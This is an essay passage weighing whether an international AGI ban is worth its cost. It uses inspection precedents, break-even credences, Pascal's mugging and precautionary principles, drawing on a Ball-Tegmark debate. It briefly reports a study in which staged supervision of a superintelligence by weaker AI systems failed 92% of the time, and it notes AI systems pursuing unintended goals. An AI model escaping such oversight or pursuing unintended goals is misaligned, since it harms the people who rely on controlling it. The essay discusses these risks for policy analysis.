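Nuclear inspectors use their powers far more. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Many countries have also signed an additional protocol that gives its inspectors access to more places, and this access can uncover things a government would rather hide. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used such access to visit three undeclared sites in Iran and found particles of man-made uranium at each, the IAEA reports.

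The International Atomic Energy Agency could not make Iran cooperate. In June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and within days Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By September Iran had stopped giving inspectors the access it owed them, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025).

There is little public evidence that inspectors have abused their powers under either treaty. The worst known case comes from Iraq, where the UN Security Council imposed inspections after the Gulf War of 1991. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors in an AI company's data centre would have similar opportunities to spy, and the company's models might be more valuable to a foreign government than Iraq's military secrets were. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive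 information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. A swab from a wall in Iran can be tested for uranium, but there is no such test for progress towards superintelligence in a data centre. If superintelligence is impossible, an accused country could never show that it had stopped trying to build it. Even for well-understood weapons, a clean inspection may not be enough to clear an accused country. In the four months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, searched the country for more than a year and found none either.

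## How likely AGI must be for a ban to be worth its cost

Nobody has added up the premium, which is the cost of a ban if AGI is impossible. Most of its parts, such as lost research and misused powers, have no obvious price. But rough guesses at the premium and at what a ban might save are enough for a skeptic to work out how likely AGI would have to be for the ban to be worth it.

### The break-even credence

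Let *p* be a person's credence that AGI is possible, from 0 to 1. Let *C* be the premium. Let *G* be the net gain from a ban if AGI turns out to be possible, after subtracting whatever the ban costs in that case. The ban is worth having when the gain, weighted by its probability, exceeds the premium, weighted by its own:

p × G > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when

p = C / (C + G)

This is the break-even credence. If *G* is positive, people with a higher credence should want the ban and those with a lower one should not.

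Suppose, for illustration, that the premium is $500 billion, about 0.4% of annual world output, and the gain is $50 trillion. The break-even credence is then 0.5 / 50.5, or about 1%. If the premium is ten times as large, the break-even credence rises to 5 / 55, or about 9%.

| | Gain of $5 trillion | Gain of $50 trillion | Gain of $500 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium of $50 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
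| Premium of $500 billion | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Premium of $5 trillion | 50% | 9% | 1% |

How likely AGI must be for a ban to be worth its cost depends only on the ratio of premium to gain. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at 3% thinks it is almost certainly impossible, but should still accept the ban in six of these nine cases.

A ban with any cost is not worth it to someone whose *p* is 0, but if *C* is 0, any *p* above 0 is enough to make a ban worthwhile, provided there is something to gain. The argument that a ban costs a skeptic nothing relies on both *p* and *C* being 0. Both sides of the inequality are then 0, so the skeptic is indifferent to the ban, as Dean Ball was to his imaginary law about the Supreme Court.

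### When a ban has nothing to insure

The gain from a ban is harder to guess than the premium. Suppose AGI is possible and, without a ban, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $2 quadrillion. The expected loss is $200 trillion. A ban that some countries ignored might halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $100 trillion. If the ban cost $0.5 trillion to run and deprived people of $49.5 trillion in benefits from safe AGI, the net gain would be $50 trillion.

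If the lost benefits are $120 trillion, the net gain becomes a loss of $20.5 trillion, and with a premium of $500 billion the formula gives a break-even credence of −2.5%. A probability can't be negative, so the formula no longer applies. No credence is high enough to justify the ban, because the ban would insure people against something they want.

Ball seems to be in this position. Evidence that AGI was near would make him like a ban less, unless it also persuaded him that AGI was dangerous. He has changed his mind about AI's dangers before. In a debate with Max Tegmark, transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said he had opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks partly because he doubted that bigger models would soon help anyone make a biological weapon. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step and was much better at biology and hacking. Ball raised his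 estimate of those risks and supported a milder California law the next year. He could describe how such a model might help someone start a pandemic, but he said nobody had given him a similarly concrete account of how AI would cause extinction.

### Banning the jet engine in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before they existed. Gizmodo reported the comparison in 2023, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

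The jet engine comparison is closer to a claim that AGI is possible than to a claim that it is impossible, because somebody did invent the jet engine. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun thinks large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. He is doubting present methods, so he may be nearly certain that AGI is possible and still think a ban premature.

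Suppose a government had banned jet engines in 1920. Engineers first ran one in 1937, so for 17 years the ban would have stopped nobody from finishing one. Also restricting turbines, as a precursor, would have done harm at once, because turbines already drove ships and power stations. Expert opinion would have been little help. In the early 1920s Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards correctly calculated that a jet flying at 250 miles an hour would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine, but aircraft later flew faster than that.

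The comparison with jets is persuasive partly because most people are glad to have them. A 1920 ban on nerve gas would have been just as premature, since a German chemist discovered the first nerve agent in 1936 while looking for insecticides, but few people would now regret such a ban. The date of a ban doesn't help settle whether AGI is more like jets or nerve gas, which is a question about *G*.

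Timing does affect *p*, though, because the relevant chance is that somebody would build AGI while the ban was in force. If the $500 billion premium is spread over 20 years, each year of the ban costs $25 billion. With a gain of $50 trillion, renewing the ban for a year is worthwhile if the chance that somebody would otherwise build AGI in that year exceeds about 1 in 2,000. Someone who expects AGI to take decades could reasonably put the chance for next year below that. But they would have to be very sure of the timing, and experts have been wrong about it before. Tegmark says that six years before the debate, most professors he knows thought machines were probably decades away from mastering language.

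This calculation also assumes that a government could start a ban in the year it was needed, but Bengio thinks laws and treaties can take decades. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is more persuasive as a point about ignorance. An official in 1920 could not have written useful safety rules for jet engines because nobody knew how they would fail. Ball similarly complains that AI standards written before anyone has experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. If so, an early ban would be more burdensome and less beneficial than a later one.

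### Zero and meaningless

A skeptic can escape the arithmetic by putting *p* at exactly 0, because then no gain is large enough to justify any premium. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against doing this for anything short of a logical contradiction. He called the advice Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Scottish church to "think it possible you may be mistaken". (They did not, and he defeated the Scottish army a month later.)

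The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, under which people revise their odds by multiplying them by a number that reflects how strong the new evidence is. Zero times any number is zero, so someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence. Someone who gives AGI a chance of one in a million, and then sees evidence a thousand times more likely if AGI is possible than if it isn't, should move to about one in a thousand.

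Landgrebe and Smith could answer that their argument comes close to showing a contradiction. But it depends partly on claims about brains and about what mathematicians can model, and people can be wrong about those, as they can about pure mathematics. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map convinced mathematicians for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that Landgrebe and Smith are right, and would give AGI a 50% chance if they were wrong. That reader's overall probability of AGI is 2.5%, which is high enough to justify the $500 billion premium but not the $5 trillion one.

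Hanna and Bender's objection is different from saying that the probability of AGI is zero, which requires some idea of what AGI would be. If the term means nothing in particular, "somebody will build AGI" can't be given a probability, not even zero. Cromwell's rule doesn't help here, because it only rules out certain probabilities, and Hanna and Bender can decline to give one.

A stop advocate can avoid this problem by dropping the word "AGI" and asking about something specific. Tegmark worked with Bengio and others on a definition of AGI that gives models a score. He said in the debate that, by this measure, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. It would be hard to insist that no machine will ever score 100%. Hanna and Bender could reasonably reply that a machine that scores 100% need not be the one stop advocates fear. ControlAI's definition, a machine that can get round the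 army and the police, is closer to that fear. A person can put a probability on such a machine without believing in general intelligence, but they then have to estimate the premium and the gain for a ban on that machine too.

### Two guesses at the chance of doom

Liron Shapira, who moderated the debate, asked both men how likely a catastrophe was if governments added no new rules. Ball said 0.01% "or something like that". Tegmark said over 90%. With three students at MIT, he had studied the most popular plan for controlling a superintelligence, in which people and weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in stages. In their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time, he said. (He is more cheerful about what will actually happen, because he expects governments to step in.)

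Each figure already combines the chance that somebody builds AGI with the chance that it escapes control, so it is not a value of *p* and can be used directly to calculate an expected loss. Ball and Tegmark were also estimating slightly different events. Ball meant AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant losing control of them.

If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and each life is valued at $1 million, the loss would be $8 quadrillion. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, but poorer countries use much lower figures. With Tegmark's probability of at least 90%, the expected loss is at least $7.2 quadrillion, which would justify almost any ban that worked. With Ball's probability of 0.01%, the expected loss is $800 billion.

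That is still more than $500 billion, so even Ball's 0.01% would justify a ban that cost $500 billion in all, worked perfectly and prevented nothing good. If the ban only halved the risk, it would save $400 billion, less than its cost, and Ball should refuse. Shapira then misstated Ball's figure as 0.1%, and Ball did not correct him. At 0.1%, the half-effective ban would save $4 trillion, and Ball should accept.

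According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball made the number up because he considers the concept unserious. He would probably reject the calculation anyway because it leaves out the benefits a ban might prevent. A 2% chance that a ban would deprive the world of $50 trillion in benefits would be an expected loss of $1 trillion, more than the $800 billion that a perfect ban would save on his estimate.

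Shapira concluded that the two men's policies follow from their estimates of the probability of doom, and that they would agree if both moved to about 25%. The expected loss at 25% is $2 quadrillion, so he is probably right that a change that large would bring them to agree. When the estimate is as low as Ball's, the benefits lost to a ban matter more than whether the risk is 0.01% or 0.02%.

Perhaps policy should not rely on figures this loose at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to prioritize some risks over others, and don't worry much about alien invasion, for example.

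*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) replies that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson thinks experts can estimate the parts of the problem from experience, since machines already beat people at many narrow tasks, AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have wiped out less capable ones. He also writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The largest survey, published that January, found that between 38% and 51% did, depending on how the researchers asked. Tokson was defending California's 2024 bill, which was much less burdensome than a ban.

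Both sides can use a range instead of a single number. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile anywhere in that range. Similarly, a skeptic whose credence in AGI is between 2% and 30% should accept a ban with a break-even probability of 1%. If the break-even probability is 9%, the range doesn't determine whether to accept the ban, and the skeptic has to narrow it or find another way to decide.

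### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The method can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough, which is a worse problem than imprecise inputs. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise to pay him back, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that he believes the bigger promise even less.

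The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible and asks how likely the claim is to be true. Pascal says there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and would use them to keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

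Pascal loses his money because he obeys Cromwell's rule and puts no limit on how much a reward can be worth. A skeptic could lose an argument about AGI in the same way. Suppose a stop advocate counts everyone who might live in the future, say 10 quadrillion people, again at $1 million each. If the skeptic gives the catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance, mainly to avoid giving it zero, the expected loss is $10 trillion, twice the larger premium. The same calculation would justify spending trillions to silence every radio transmitter on Earth in case hostile aliens are listening.

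Yudkowsky, who named the puzzle, argues for a ban because he thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, so his argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. The problem arises when someone tells skeptics that any doubt at all about AGI being impossible is enough to justify a ban.

Not every small probability leads to this trap. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people wrongly dismiss risks of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 as Pascal's wagers, and suggests that the problem starts at around 1 in 10 billion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can learn to reason about probabilities of 1 in 10,000 but will mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. Ball's 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, so he can't dismiss it merely for being small. A skeptic who really believes the probability is 1 in a billion has better grounds for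 ignoring the calculation, since nobody can distinguish a credence of 1 in a billion from one a thousand times smaller.

### Better safe than sorry

Some people would rather not calculate, and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many others, some much stricter.

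*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains the philosopher Neil Manson's finding that every version of the principle has three parts: a harm, the amount of evidence needed, and a remedy. In the case for a ban, the harm is extinction and the remedy is prohibition. When the only evidence required is that nobody can rule the harm out, Manson calls the result the catastrophe principle.

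Manson objects that any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. If mere possibility is enough, the catastrophe principle therefore both requires a ban on AGI and forbids one. A ban might start a war with a country that refused to join. Ball fears that licensing AI would make it more likely that a small group comes to rule over a powerless majority. Manson's objection resembles an old reply to Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God in case God punishes unbelievers. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe only to be safe.

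A stop advocate can answer that extinction is much more plausible than these side effects. That is a fair answer, but it needs evidence about how likely each one is, so the advocate still has to compare probabilities. Turner and Hartzell add that "Precautionary measures are never free." They also distinguish giving up a dangerous activity from making it safer or preparing to repair the damage. A ban gives up the activity. Someone who accepted the precautionary principle could instead make the activity safer by containing hacking agents, or prepare for damage by training people to run water pumps by hand.

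*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the broader objection that the principle, read strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Sunstein argued that people fail to notice this because they look at one danger at a time, and because losses bother them more than benefits they never receive. In the debate about AGI, someone who pictures extinction may forget the patients whose cures a ban would delay.

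Defenders of the principle reply that hardly anyone applies it to all risks. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Extinction is worse than a late cure, but the reply is weaker against the danger of a war. It also won't persuade a skeptic who is sure that AGI is impossible.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more careful version in 2006, based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein's later article quotes, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second. But following maximin can be absurdly cautious. It means choosing a plan worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5, which gives up a large possible gain to avoid a slightly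 worse result.

Gardiner recommends maximin only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and the dangers are realistic.

Landgrebe and Smith would say that neither the first nor the last condition is met, because they claim to know that the probability is practically nil and they think the danger is imaginary. Newport, who thinks nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, fits the first condition quite well, but it is harder to say whether Newport would find the danger realistic enough to meet the last. Philosophers have not agreed on how realistic a danger must be. Hopster, who reviews several proposals, notes that one philosopher calls this condition an "anti-paranoia requirement".

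Ball doesn't meet the second condition, because he cares a great deal about what advanced AI could do for people. Even a skeptic who expects nothing from AGI may not meet it, because a precursor rule would also restrict useful systems, such as the hacking agents that test hospitals' defences.

Gardiner's everyday example of sensible precaution is buying insurance. People pay more for it than they expect to get back, because losing a house hurts more than many small payments do. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. A skeptic who tripled the weight of a ban's benefits for this reason would lower the break-even probability from 9% to about 3%. But the skeptic would also have to give extra weight to a war over the ban, which would raise the figure again.

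Sunstein eventually accepted strong precautions when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting would be unwise. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He first considers a simpler case, in which people can pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. He says they should of course pay, but adds that real policies rarely cost so little.
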